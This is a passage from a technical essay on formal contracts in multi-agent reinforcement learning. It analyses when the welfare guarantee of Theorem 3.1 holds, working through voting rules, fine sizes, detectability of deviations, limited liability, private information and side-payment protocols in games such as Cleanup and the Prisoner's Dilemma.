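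$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s_0) - \sum_{i=2}^{n} \left( V_i(s_0) - V_i^{\pi^*}(s_0) \right) = W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} V_i(s_0)$$

which is the limit from the first step.

### Why the responders accept

Under this contract, a responder earns the same whether it accepts or refuses. The definition of an equilibrium therefore allows it to refuse, which would make the contract fail.

Suppose it does refuse. The proposer can then add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to each responder's signing transfer. Every responder now strictly gains from accepting, so refusing is no longer an equilibrium choice. (With several responders, this assumes that they answer in turn.) The proposer gets

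$$W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} V_i(s_0) - (n-1)\varepsilon$$

But the proposer would do better by offering $\varepsilon/2$, and better still by offering $\varepsilon/4$. It could always offer less, so it has no best offer. In an equilibrium, every agent does as well as it can given what the others do, so the proposer would need a best offer. Therefore, no equilibrium exists in which the responders refuse and the proposer gets less than its limit.

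If $\pi^*$ brings no gain over the original game, the most the proposer can get is its own rejection value, so it may as well propose the null contract or one that the others reject. Either way, the agents play the original game, whose equilibrium already maximizes welfare.

The step with $\varepsilon$ requires that the proposer can adjust offers by arbitrarily small amounts. If transfers came only in whole units, an indifferent responder could refuse and hold out for one more unit. The proposer would pay the extra unit as long as the contract still left the proposer better off than a refusal, and play would still be efficient.

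### From the proposer's reward to total reward

We now know that the proposer gets exactly $W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} V_i(s_0)$ in every equilibrium. Suppose that it does so with some contract under which the agents play $\pi$. Its reward is the total $W(\pi)$ minus whatever the responders get, and they get at least their rejection values, so

$$W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} V_i(s_0) \;\leq\; W(\pi) - \sum_{i=2}^{n} V_i(s_0)$$

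The sums are the same on both sides, so they cancel, leaving $W^* \leq W(\pi)$. No policy's welfare can exceed $W^*$, so $W(\pi) = W^*$.

Economists call an agent in the proposer's position a residual claimant because it gives the others fixed amounts and keeps the rest. The fixed amounts here are the rejection values, which don't depend on the contract. The proposer therefore has to maximize the total reward to maximize its own, even though it doesn't care about anyone else's. In Harvest, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1, but the loss of later apples falls partly on others. A proposer that planned to do this would have to compensate the others for their share of the loss, or they wouldn't sign.

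The proof requires a forcing contract to be available because it guarantees the proposer a particular reward, and the proposer won't accept less. But if a simpler contract gives the proposer the same reward, it may propose that one instead, and the last step of the proof shows that play under the simpler contract is also efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine on defection and an equal division of all rewards both lead to cooperation, and with the right signing transfer either one gives the proposer its limit of 0.

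The argument also works whichever equilibrium would follow a refusal. If a refusal in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leads to constant defection, the responder's rejection value is $-2/(1-\gamma)$. The best possible welfare is also $-2/(1-\gamma)$, so the proposer gets 0. If the agents are patient and a refusal leads to cooperation, the responder's rejection value is $-1/(1-\gamma)$. The proposer also gets $-1/(1-\gamma)$, so it gains nothing from the contract. The agents cooperate in both cases, and only the division of the reward differs.

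### Cleanup with two agents

Suppose two agents, A and B, play a version of Cleanup in which each would earn 10 over the whole episode without a contract, because neither cleans much. If B cleaned throughout and A harvested, A would earn 100 and B nothing. A proposer would compare this plan with two others. The agents could take turns cleaning the river, which wastes time on walking, or A could clean while B harvests, though B harvests a little more slowly than A.

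If A proposes, its contract specifies one of these plans, enforces it with fines, and includes a signing transfer that leaves B with its rejection value of 10.

| Plan | A's apples | B's apples | Total | Signing transfer | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 10 | 10 | 20 | none | 10 | 10 |
| Take turns at the river | 40 | 40 | 80 | B pays A 30 | 70 | 10 |
| A cleans, B harvests | 0 | 90 | 90 | B pays A 80 | 80 | 10 |
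| B cleans, A harvests | 100 | 0 | 100 | A pays B 10 | 90 | 10 |

A always ends with the total minus 10, so A's best plan is the one with the highest total, no matter how many apples A itself eats. A would even rather clean all day and eat no apples than take turns, because the total is then 90 instead of 80 and A collects the difference through the signing transfer.

The contract for the last plan needs both the fine for leaving the river, which gets B to clean, and the signing transfer, which gets B to sign. If the contract only fined B, B would refuse to sign, since it would earn nothing under the contract and can have 10 without one. If the contract only paid B 10 for signing, B would take the 10 and then act as it would have anyway.

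Now suppose B proposes instead. A's rejection value is also 10, so B gets the total minus 10 and therefore prefers the same plan. B cleans, A harvests 100 apples, and A pays B 90 for signing. B ends with 90 despite eating no apples, and A ends with 10. The river is as clean as before and the agents eat the same number of apples, but their shares are reversed.

The agents together gain 80 from the contract, and the proposer takes all of it. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* acknowledges that only the proposer gains, and the theorem does not require the split to be fair.

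### Why responders must be able to pay

When B proposes, A has to pay 90 before it has eaten any apples, and the contract also threatens it with heavy fines. In a simulation, this only means adding negative numbers to A's reward, but economic models often forbid such payments. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a principal who pays agents to act on its behalf, and describes a standard assumption called limited liability, under which these payments can't be negative.

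The proof of Theorem 3.1 fails under this rule, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose the row agent proposes the contract and the column agent can receive transfers but not make them.

If the row agent cooperates, the column agent can get 0 by defecting, and the row agent cannot fine it. A contract for mutual cooperation must therefore leave the column agent with at least 0. Total reward under mutual cooperation is -2, so the row agent would get at most -2, which is no more than it gets without a contract.

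The row agent can do better by defecting and paying the column agent to cooperate. Against a defector, the column agent gets -3 by cooperating instead of -2, so a payment of 1 makes up for its loss. The column agent then ends with -2, its rejection value. The row agent gets 0 from the game and pays 1, ending with -1. No other contract gives the row agent more under this rule. But the agents' total is now -3, when it could have been -2.

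The row agent has stopped acting in the group's interest because it no longer keeps everything above the column agent's rejection value. Under mutual cooperation, the column agent would have to get 2 more than that value to resist the temptation to defect. A fine removes the temptation without giving the column agent anything, and a signing transfer then moves the rest of the gain to the proposer, who gets 0 from mutual cooperation. The theorem therefore requires that responders can lose reward as well as receive it.

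A contract can sometimes replace fines with rewards, since an agent's choice depends only on the difference between what it gets for the right action and for the wrong one. Instead of fining a cleaner 5 for each step it spends away from the river, the others could pay it 5 for each step it spends there. The cleaner can offset these rewards by paying the others when the contract is signed. But this again requires the cleaner to pay up front, so it doesn't solve the problem of limited liability.

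### An agent that proposes repeatedly

In the basic augmented game, the proposer can offer a contract only once, before play begins. Proposition A.1, in the appendix to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, extends the result to games in which one agent makes proposals repeatedly, where every subgame-perfect equilibrium also maximizes welfare.

This isn't obvious, because an agent that can make a new offer later might have an incentive to deplete the shared resource under the first contract. In the two-agent Cleanup example, suppose that A proposes a contract at the start and another halfway through, each covering half of the episode, and that there is no discounting. If B cleans throughout, A harvests 50 apples in each half. Without a contract, each agent earns 5 per half.

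In the second half, A leaves B with 5 and keeps 45. B foresees this at the start, so it expects 5 from the second half whether or not it signs the first contract. A can therefore get B to sign by offering it another 5 for the first half. Over the whole episode, B gets 10 and A gets 90, the same split as with a single proposal.

Now suppose A could use the first contract to strip the orchard, which would bring in 70 apples in the first half but leave only 20 for the second. The total would fall from 100 to 90. B would refuse a first contract that left it with less than 10 over the whole episode, so A would get 80 instead of 90. Since A also collects the gain from the second contract, it would bear the whole loss from stripping the orchard, so it leaves the orchard intact.

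## What must hold for the guarantee to apply

Before relying on Theorem 3.1, a designer has to check how the agents vote, how large the transfers can be, what the contract can observe, and what the agents know and want. If one of these is wrong, the agents may refuse every contract, or sign one and then ignore it. This section starts with voting and transfer sizes because their problems follow directly from the paper's definitions and small changes to the game fix them.

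### Votes that change nothing

In the augmented game described above, proposing a contract counts as consenting to it, so only the responders vote. In the 2023 version of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, all agents, including the proposer, vote simultaneously, and the contract needs every vote. This allows a deadlock even with two agents.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and the contract with a fine of 1.5. If both agents accept, they go on to cooperate and get -1 each. Otherwise they both defect and get -2 each. The vote is therefore a small game of its own:

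| | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer accepts | -1, -1 | -2, -2 |
| Proposer refuses | -2, -2 | -2, -2 |

If either the proposer or the responder refuses, the other gets -2 however it votes. Both refusing is therefore an equilibrium, although both would prefer the contract.

Suppose both agents refuse every contract and defect in the original game. Neither can change the outcome by changing its own vote or proposing a different contract, because the other will still refuse. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a total payoff of -4, while the best possible total is -2, so the theorem is false under this voting rule. A richer contract space doesn't help, since the agents refuse everything in it.

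The proof goes wrong where the proposer adds $\varepsilon$ to a responder's signing transfer to break its indifference. The responder then prefers having the contract, but gains from voting for it only if everyone else also votes for it.

With two agents, it's enough to count the proposal as the proposer's consent. The responder then decides alone and accepts any contract that leaves it better off. With three or more agents, the responders should also vote in turn and see the earlier votes, which avoids the stalemate between responders described above.

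The designer could instead keep the simultaneous vote and assume that agents never cast a weakly dominated vote, meaning one that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Refusing a contract that would benefit the agent is weakly dominated, because it leaves the agent worse off when everyone else accepts and makes no difference otherwise. Under this assumption, agents all accept a contract that would benefit each of them.

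Trial-and-error learners may not satisfy this assumption. An agent's average advantage from accepting is its gain from the contract times the probability that all the others accept. With five voters who each accept half the time, this probability is 1 in 16. If each accepts only a tenth of the time, it is 1 in 10,000, and an agent will hardly detect any difference in reward between accepting and rejecting. Changing the voting rule is safer because it doesn't depend on how the agents learn.

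Dropping the unanimity requirement would also end the deadlock, but a contract that binds only those who accept it would bring back the original dilemma. In Cleanup, for example, an agent could refuse to help pay the cleaner and still eat the apples.

### Fines that are too small

Theorem 3.1 requires a contract space with transfers of up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is too low if rewards can be negative. When rewards range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, deviating can raise an agent's reward at every step from the worst possible to the best, a gain of up to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

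A game with a single move shows the problem. Let $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, so that the theorem's bound is 1. Only agent 1 has a choice. It can comply, which gives the two agents -0.9 and 1, or deviate, which gives them 1 and -1. Complying is better for the group, with a total of 0.1 instead of 0, but agent 1 gains 1.9 by deviating. Here is what agent 1 gets under three contracts:

| Contract | Agent 1 complies | Agent 1 deviates | Does it comply? |
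|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1 | -0.9 | 0 | No |
| Fine of 2 | -0.9 | -1 | Yes |
| Fine of 1, and a bonus of 1 for complying | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

The bonus keeps every transfer within the theorem's bound. Agent 2 pays the bonus, and a signing transfer can settle in advance who bears the cost. This might suggest that the bound is right and only the contract in the proof needs changing.

But bonuses are not a general solution, because some other agent has to pay for them. Suppose three agents each choose whether to comply, and no transfer can exceed 1. If all comply, each gets -0.3, for a total of -0.9. If one deviates, it gets 1 and the other two get -1 each, for a total of -1. If more than one deviates, everyone gets -1. The total is therefore highest when all three comply. Transfers must sum to zero, so when all three comply, at least one agent gets no bonus and ends up with -0.3 or less. If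 that agent deviates instead, it gets 1 and pays a fine of at most 1, so it ends up with at least 0. No contract within this limit can therefore make all three comply. With a higher limit, a fine of 2, shared between the other agents, makes complying the best choice whatever the others do.

The simplest fix is to define $R_{\max}$ as the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, as in the previous section, which doubles the bound here. Games that last many steps may need even larger fines, since the proof must also rule out bad equilibria under the contract. With five agents, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem's bound is 100, but the rough argument given with the proof requires a fine above 496.

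These are worst-case figures. To get a better figure for a particular game, a designer can make all agents but one follow the chosen policy and train the remaining agent without fines. The designer then measures how much more reward that agent gets than it would by complying, starting from states throughout the episode.

The learning algorithm must also train the agent on the full fine. Some algorithms clip every reward to between -1 and 1 to keep training stable. With clipping, a fine of 100 and a fine of 1 both become a reward of -1 on a step where the agent earns nothing else.

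The abstract of the journal version by Haupt and colleagues still claims the guarantee for all subgame-perfect equilibria, "given a sufficiently rich space of contracts". It doesn't mention a voting rule or a limit on transfers, so anyone implementing the scheme should check the definitions they use for both.

### What the contract can observe

The second part of Theorem 3.1 requires detectable deviations, so that the next state reveals anyone who departs from the chosen policy $\pi^*$. To state this condition exactly, write $N(s, a)$ for the set of states that can follow when the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose agent $i$ takes some other action $a_i'$ while the others comply. Deviations are detectable if, in every state $s$,

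$$N\big(s, (a_i', \pi^*_{-i}(s))\big) \cap N\big(s, \pi^*(s)\big) = \varnothing$$

for every agent $i$ and every such action, and if deviations by two different agents never lead to the same next state. ($\pi^*_{-i}$ means the policies of everyone except $i$.)

When this holds, a contract for a game with 100 states and five agents who have eight actions each needs only $|S|^2 = 10{,}000$ entries instead of 3,276,800. (A game with more states than joint actions gets no such saving.)

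*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* defines detectability for one deviating agent at a time. This is enough to make $\pi^*$ an equilibrium, since an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by single agents, but it may not exclude other equilibria, in which several agents deviate from $\pi^*$ together.

Suppose three agents each have to clean one stretch of a river. If only one skips its work, its stretch stays dirty, which identifies it. But if agents 1 and 2 both skip theirs, so much waste builds up that the current carries it down to agent 3's stretch, and the river looks as if only agent 3 had been idle. Under the forcing contract, agent 3 then pays the fine $F$, and agents 1 and 2 get $F/2$ each. If agent 1 had cleaned, agent 2's stretch would have been dirty, agent 2 would have paid, and agent 1 would still have received $F/2$. The fine therefore gives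 agent 1 no reason to clean, and the same is true for agent 2. A designer can avoid this by ensuring that the next state always identifies every deviator.

In another respect, the definition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a stretch of river is dirty after a step with probability 0.5 if the agent cleaned it and 0.6 if it didn't. A dirty stretch doesn't prove that the agent was idle, but with a fine of $F$ for each dirty stretch, an idle agent still pays $0.1F$ more on average than a working one. If the agent gains 1 by being idle, any fine above 10 will deter it. Working agents pay the fine half the time, but signing transfers can compensate them on average. This works if the agents care only about average reward and the evidence points to one agent rather than another.

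### When only the total is visible

Sometimes the evidence shows that someone slacked but not who. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for people who produce something together. (Moral hazard is the temptation to do less than agreed when nobody can see one's effort.)

Suppose each of $n$ agents chooses how much effort $a_i$ to put into tending an orchard. This effort adds $a_i$ apples to the harvest and subtracts $a_i^2/2$ from the agent's payoff. The agents' total payoff is highest when each chooses $a_i = 1$, because any further effort would subtract more than it adds. The program receives only the harvest $x = a_1 + \dots + a_n$ as input and gives agent $i$ a share $s_i(x)$. The shares add up to $x$, as they would if the harvest were split equally and then adjusted by a contract with zero-sum transfers.

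With equal shares, an agent that produces one more apple gets only $1/n$ of it, so it chooses an effort of $1/n$. Five agents then get a total of 0.9 after costs, when they could have had 2.5.

No other way of dividing the harvest leads to full effort either. Suppose each agent is meant to contribute 1, but one slacks a little and the harvest falls by a small amount $\delta$. That agent saves almost $\delta$ in effort, so its share has to fall by at least that much to deter it from slacking. The program can't determine which of the $n$ agents caused the shortfall, so it has to cut every share by almost $\delta$, which adds up to almost $n\delta$. But the harvest is only $\delta$ smaller, so the remaining apples have to go to someone, and whoever gets them has too little reason to work.

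A shorter argument uses calculus. For each agent to choose full effort, its share must rise by one apple for every extra apple, but all the shares together can rise by only one. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a "fake proof" because it excludes only differentiable rules, and a designer might well choose a rule with jumps. The argument from a small shortfall covers those rules too.

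This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.1. The first part of the theorem applies if a contract can depend on each agent's effort, but neither part applies if it can depend only on the harvest, because deviations then aren't detectable. The easiest fix is to record who did what. In a simulated river, for example, the program could mark each cleaned square with the identity of the agent who cleaned it.

If that isn't possible, the designer can drop the requirement that transfers sum to zero. Holmstrom concluded that teams need a principal, an outside party who runs an incentive scheme that doesn't balance the budget. In a simulation, the program can act as the principal by destroying reward. With two agents in the orchard, it could divide the harvest equally and fine each agent half an apple for every apple the harvest falls short of 2. An agent that causes a shortfall of one apple then loses half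 an apple from its share and half an apple in fines, so it bears the whole loss. The only equilibrium is now for each agent to exert an effort of 1. No agent goes above 1, since an extra apple never brings it more than one apple's worth of reward. If the harvest is below 2, an agent contributing less than 1 gains by doing more.

Nobody pays these fines in equilibrium, so the program doesn't destroy any reward. The proof of the theorem also still holds, because all it requires of transfers is that they create no new reward.

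This repair depends on the agents' attitude to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that Holmstrom's scheme produces the best effort levels if agents are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff, but not always if they are risk-averse. With risk-averse agents, a contract that balances the budget can sometimes succeed. Rasmusen's "massacre" contract punishes all agents but one when output is too low. With three agents, a random draw could spare one, who then receives 5 from each of the others. An agent that causes a shortfall has a one-in-three chance of gaining 10 and a two-in-three chance of losing 5, which averages zero. This might deter a risk-averse agent but not a standard reinforcement learner, which maximizes average reward, so destroying reward is the better choice for such learners.

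### Private knowledge

The theorem assumes that all agents see the full state and know the game, including one another's rewards. The proposer uses this knowledge to work out each responder's rejection value and offer exactly that much. If it has to guess that value, it may offer too little.

In the earlier two-agent version of Cleanup, the agents could harvest 100 apples if B cleaned and A gathered, and each expected 10 without a contract. Now suppose that B may know of a second orchard, so that its rejection value could be anything from 0 to 80, with every value equally likely, and only B knows which. If A offers terms that leave B with $b$ in total, B accepts with probability $b/80$. A then gets $100 - b$ instead of 10, so its expected gain is

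$$(90 - b) \cdot \frac{b}{80}$$

This is largest at $b = 45$, so A risks a refusal rather than paying enough to rule it out. B refuses that offer 44% of the time, even though the contract would always raise the total, which is at most 90 without it.

If the uncertainty is small compared with the gain, it does no harm. When B's rejection value lies between 5 and 15, A's best offer is 15, which B always accepts. The agents get the full 100 apples, and B usually keeps a little more than its rejection value.

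A proposer that deals with the same agents many times can also learn what to offer. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) studied a principal that learns to adapt contracts in a sequential social dilemma where agents have hidden differences, which often lead to unequal wealth under identical rules. A principal that valued fairness learned simple linear contracts, the same for every agent, that evened out the results without lowering overall performance. However, their principal is a separate party, while the proposer in an augmented game is one of the players and tries to maximize its own reward.

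### Reward that moves without loss

One unit taken from an agent must be worth one unit to whoever receives it. Suppose that in the Escape Room, agent 2 loses 1 by pulling the lever, agent 1 gains only 1.5 from it, and half of every payment is lost in transfer. Even if agent 1 pays its entire gain, agent 2 receives 0.75, which is less than its loss. The agents would gain 0.5 in total if agent 2 pulled the lever, but no contract can get it to do so.

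Agents also need enough reward to cover their transfers, since the proposer may prefer an inefficient contract under limited liability, as the previous section showed. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) studied agents who work on a project in sequence, know things the principal doesn't, and can make side deals. They found that the Coase theorem fails under limited liability, so how the gains are divided among the agents becomes one of the principal's main tools. Under Theorem 3.1, by contrast, the division doesn't affect total reward. A designer who gives agents budgets they can't overdraw therefore has to consider how the gains are divided as well as the fines.

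### Reasoning backwards

A responder has to predict how everyone will behave under a contract before it votes. If its prediction is slightly off, it may reject a contract that would leave it no better off than having no contract.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 1.5, a responder that wrongly sees a 30% chance of the proposer defecting anyway expects -1.15 from cooperating under the contract, instead of -1. If the proposer asks for 0.6 on signing, the responder expects -1.75 and still accepts, since refusing gives it -2. If the proposer asks for 0.95, the responder expects -2.1 and refuses. With correct predictions, it would have accepted both offers. Proposers that face inexperienced agents should therefore ask for less than those agents would accept if they predicted correctly.

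Small doubts can do more damage when each agent also has to interpret the others' moves. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg, Holden and colleagues (2012) examined multi-stage procedures for making people reveal what they know. In their main example, a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court can't tell. The buyer reports the value, and the seller can challenge a low report. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine and receives a new offer, designed so that the buyer accepts it only if the good is really worth 14. The buyer tells the truth if the value is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

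The procedure breaks down if each side may have misjudged the value, however rarely. Suppose the buyer is expected to report honestly. A seller who believes the good is worth 14 and hears a report of 10 will conclude the buyer made an honest mistake. The seller then expects the buyer to turn down the new offer, so it doesn't challenge the report, and the buyer can safely lie. Aghion and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every multi-stage procedure that achieves a goal no single-stage procedure could guarantee in all its Nash equilibria. For each one, there are arbitrarily small doubts that add a bad sequential equilibrium (a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium for games with hidden information).

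Formal contracts avoid the problem in the example because the program observes the states and actions that determine the transfers, so agents don't have to report anything. Fines that are larger than necessary also leave room for small errors. With a fine of 1.5, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so it stays better if the agents slightly misjudge the payoffs.

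The claim that every equilibrium is efficient holds less widely, and it can fail if the proposer knows something that the responders don't. Suppose only agent 2 can reach the lever in the Escape Room. Pulling it costs 1, except in one game in a million, when it costs 20. Only agent 1 knows which kind of game they are in. There is still a good equilibrium, in which agent 1 always offers 2 for pulling the lever and agent 2 accepts. But agent 2 might instead treat any offer as a sign that the lever costs 20, and refuse to pull it for less than that. Agent 1 earns only 10 by leaving, so it offers nothing. Since no offer ever comes, agent 2 never finds out that its suspicion is wrong. This is also a sequential equilibrium, and both agents get 0, even though they could almost always have shared 9.

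Agent 1 could solve this problem by offering 2 for pulling the lever and promising to cover any cost above 1. In an ordinary game, the promise requires no extra transfer from agent 1. Agent 2 comes out 1 ahead whatever agent 1 knows, so it has no reason to refuse. The program that makes the transfers only needs access to the actual cost of pulling the lever.

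## Who proposes, and who gets the gain

In the two-agent version of Cleanup, agent A ends with 90 apples if it proposes the contract and 10 if agent B does, although they follow the same plan either way. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell see no problem with this when a fleet of robots has to coordinate on locations, but they call it clearly unfair in other settings (*Get It in Writing*, 2023, the conference version of their paper).

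Christoffersen and colleagues argue that letting several agents propose, the obvious remedy, would break Theorem 3.1, because an agent could use its own contract to steer the game towards states where it will have a high rejection value when someone else proposes. They support this with a short example in the appendix.

### When the right to propose changes hands

The example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Agent 1 proposes a contract for each round as long as the agents play (C, D), where agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects. After any other outcome, the right to propose passes permanently to agent 2.

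Once agent 2 has this right, it proposes mutual cooperation in every round and charges agent 1 a signing payment of 1. Agent 1 then gets -2 per round, its rejection value, and agent 2 gets 0. So agent 1 seems to have a reason to keep the right by having the agents play (C, D), although this gives them a total of -3 per round instead of -2.

In the supposed equilibrium, agent 1 proposes a contract that forces (C, D) and makes agent 2 pay enough to leave them with $-2+\varepsilon$ and $-1-\varepsilon$. If agent 2 refuses, both defect in that round and agent 2 gets -2. It then takes over as proposer and gets 0 in every later round. It therefore accepts if

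$$\frac{-1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \geq -2, \quad \text{that is, if } \varepsilon \leq 1 - 2\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1/4$, agent 1 can set $\varepsilon$ to 1/2. Each agent then gets -1.5 per round, for a discounted total of -2 over the whole game. Welfare is -4, compared with $-2/(1-\gamma)$, or about -2.67, under permanent cooperation.

But this isn't an equilibrium if the agents can make signing payments freely, because agent 1 has a better offer. It can propose mutual cooperation for a single round, charge agent 2 a signing payment of 1, and let the right to propose go. Agent 2 gets -2 in this round and 0 from then on, exactly what it would get by refusing. (If it hesitates, a payment of 0.9 makes accepting strictly better.) Agent 1 gets 0 in this round and -2 in every later one. Its value is

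$$\frac{-2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{-1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is an improvement of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1/4$, agent 1 gets about -0.67 instead of -2. A cap on payments doesn't rescue the example either, since the better offer needs a single payment of 1 and the contract that forces (C, D) needs a payment of 1.5 in every round.

The right to propose is valuable, but agent 2 can pay for it in advance, so agent 1 loses nothing by giving it up. The same reasoning applies more widely. Suppose that two agents play a Markov game, that one of them proposes a contract before every step, and that each contract covers one step. As in the proof of Theorem 3.1, the proposer keeps everything above the responder's rejection value, now and later, so it picks the joint action with the highest total. Welfare in equilibrium then satisfies

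$$W(s) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[W(s')\right] \right\}$$

This is the Bellman equation for a single controller who maximizes total reward, and its only bounded solution is the highest possible welfare. The equation doesn't depend on who proposes, so the right to propose can pass between agents without any loss of welfare if fines can be large enough and signing payments are unrestricted.

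The worry is justified when one agent can't give the other enough in advance. Suppose A can strip an orchard now for 20 apples or leave it for later. If the orchard survives, the agents can later get 100 apples in total from it under a contract, or 5 each without one. If A will also propose the later contract, it expects 95 apples and leaves the orchard alone. If B will propose it, A expects only 5, so B has to give A at least 15 in advance to save the orchard. If B can give only 10 in advance, A strips the orchard, and the agents get 20 apples in total instead of 100.

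### When everyone makes offers at once

Problems can arise more easily when all agents make promises at the same time and don't need each other's consent. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) analysed such games in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. In the first stage, every player announces binding promises to pay the others, and the payments can depend on everyone's actions. In the second stage, the players act.

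Their leading example is a Prisoner's Dilemma about a public good, such as a shared well. Each player can contribute (C) or not (N):

| | Column: C | Column: N |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| Row: N | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to give the other player 2 for contributing, an arrangement that looks like Coase's bargain. Each player then does at least as well by contributing, whatever the other does, and both can end up with 2.

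The row player, however, can do better. If the column player has promised 2, the row player can promise to pay slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either player makes, including its own. With the excess written as $\varepsilon$, the payoffs become:

| | Column: C | Column: N |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | $2-2\varepsilon$, $2+2\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$, $3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row: N | $3-\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ | 0, 0 |

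The row player has made contributing worse for itself than not contributing. The column player knows this and contributes anyway, because it then gets $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. The row player ends with almost 3 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a test for two-player games. If the players don't randomize over their promises, an outcome can occur in equilibrium only if it gives each player at least what they could secure if they alone made promises. Here that amount is 3 for each player, and no outcome gives them 6 in total. Therefore, in every equilibrium of the two-stage game, the players randomize over what to promise and the result is inefficient.

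Some Prisoner's Dilemmas pass the test. In the one used in the earlier sections, a player that defects and pays the other to cooperate ends with -1, the same as under mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to deviate from the efficient outcome.

In the public goods game, a player prefers the inefficient outcome even when it is the only one making promises. It can offer payments but can't demand any, which is the same problem that limited liability caused for Theorem 3.1. The proposer of a formal contract can fine the other agent and charge it for signing. Both rejection values are 0, so this proposer could get the full total of 4 from mutual contribution and would have no reason to prefer an outcome worth 3.

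Promises can even spoil a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | -10, -10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Player 1 gets 1 in that outcome but would get 2 if the roles were reversed, so it promises to pay 20 to player 2 if that first outcome occurs. The payoffs there become -19 for player 1 and 22 for player 2. Going straight is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 therefore gets 2 without ever paying the 20, player 2 gets 0, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

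The promise eliminates the better equilibrium and leaves the worse one, which already existed in the original game. An acceptance stage would prevent this. If player 2 expected to get 2 without a contract, it would refuse any contract that left it with less.

Jackson and Wilkie's results are more favourable with three or more players. A player can commit to avoiding an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum $M$ if it takes that action. To cancel this commitment, one of the others would have to pay back $2M$ while receiving only $M$. As a result, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game survives, as does any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than one of these equilibria. Efficient outcomes become possible, but the inefficient equilibria remain. If groups of players can coordinate their promises, the results become closer to those for two players.

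The order of the promises may also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* studies two players who take turns making offers, and reports that alternating offers allow more efficiency, in a certain sense, than simultaneous ones. Jackson and Wilkie had expected the order to make little difference as long as each player can respond to the others.

Jackson and Wilkie also suggest an agreement that rules out any further promises, which is the more useful remedy for a designer. The augmented game already rules them out because the signed contract is the only way to transfer reward. The problem returns if a designer adds another way, such as binding promises that any agent can make after signing.

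### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues keep the unilateral promises but make them small. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Each player promises additional payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a cap $\delta$ per outcome. The money can go to other players or to nobody, in which case the player burns it.
2. Everyone sees the promises.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to the first step. If anyone objects, they play the game with all the payments promised so far.

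They demonstrate it on this game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 0 | -2, -2 |
| Player 1: B | -2, -2 | 10, -3 |

Player 2 always does better with A, so the only equilibrium is (A, A), which gives both players 0. The highest total payoff is 7, at (B, B), but player 2 would need a payment to play B.

If player 1 could make unlimited promises, player 2 would be worse off than without them. Player 1 could promise player 2 a payment of 3 at (A, A), which would make B the better choice for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 would then get -2 from A and -3 from B, so a promise of slightly more than 1 at (B, B) would get it to choose B. Player 1 would get almost 9 and player 2 about -2.

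With a cap of 1, player 1 can instead promise one more unit at (B, B) in each of six rounds. The payoffs there change as follows:

$$(10,-3) \to (9,-2) \to (8,-1) \to (7,0) \to (6,1) \to (5,2) \to (4,3)$$

Player 1 then ends the commitment phase, and both play B. If either player departs from this plan, the phase ends and both play A.

This threat is credible because (A, A) remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who switches from A to B while the other stays with A drops from 0 to -2, and a promise of at most 1 can't make up for that loss. So if player 1 stops after one payment, hoping to get 9, it gets 0. If it tries to bind itself to B, it fails because that takes more than one round and there is no second round. Both players do better by continuing to (4, 3).

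The general theorem covers finite games in which the players choose once, simultaneously. The game must have a Nash equilibrium that doesn't disappear when payoffs change slightly. For any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, there is a cap $\delta$ for which the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that division. The number of rounds grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, and Geffner and colleagues give no explicit formula for how small $\delta$ has to be.

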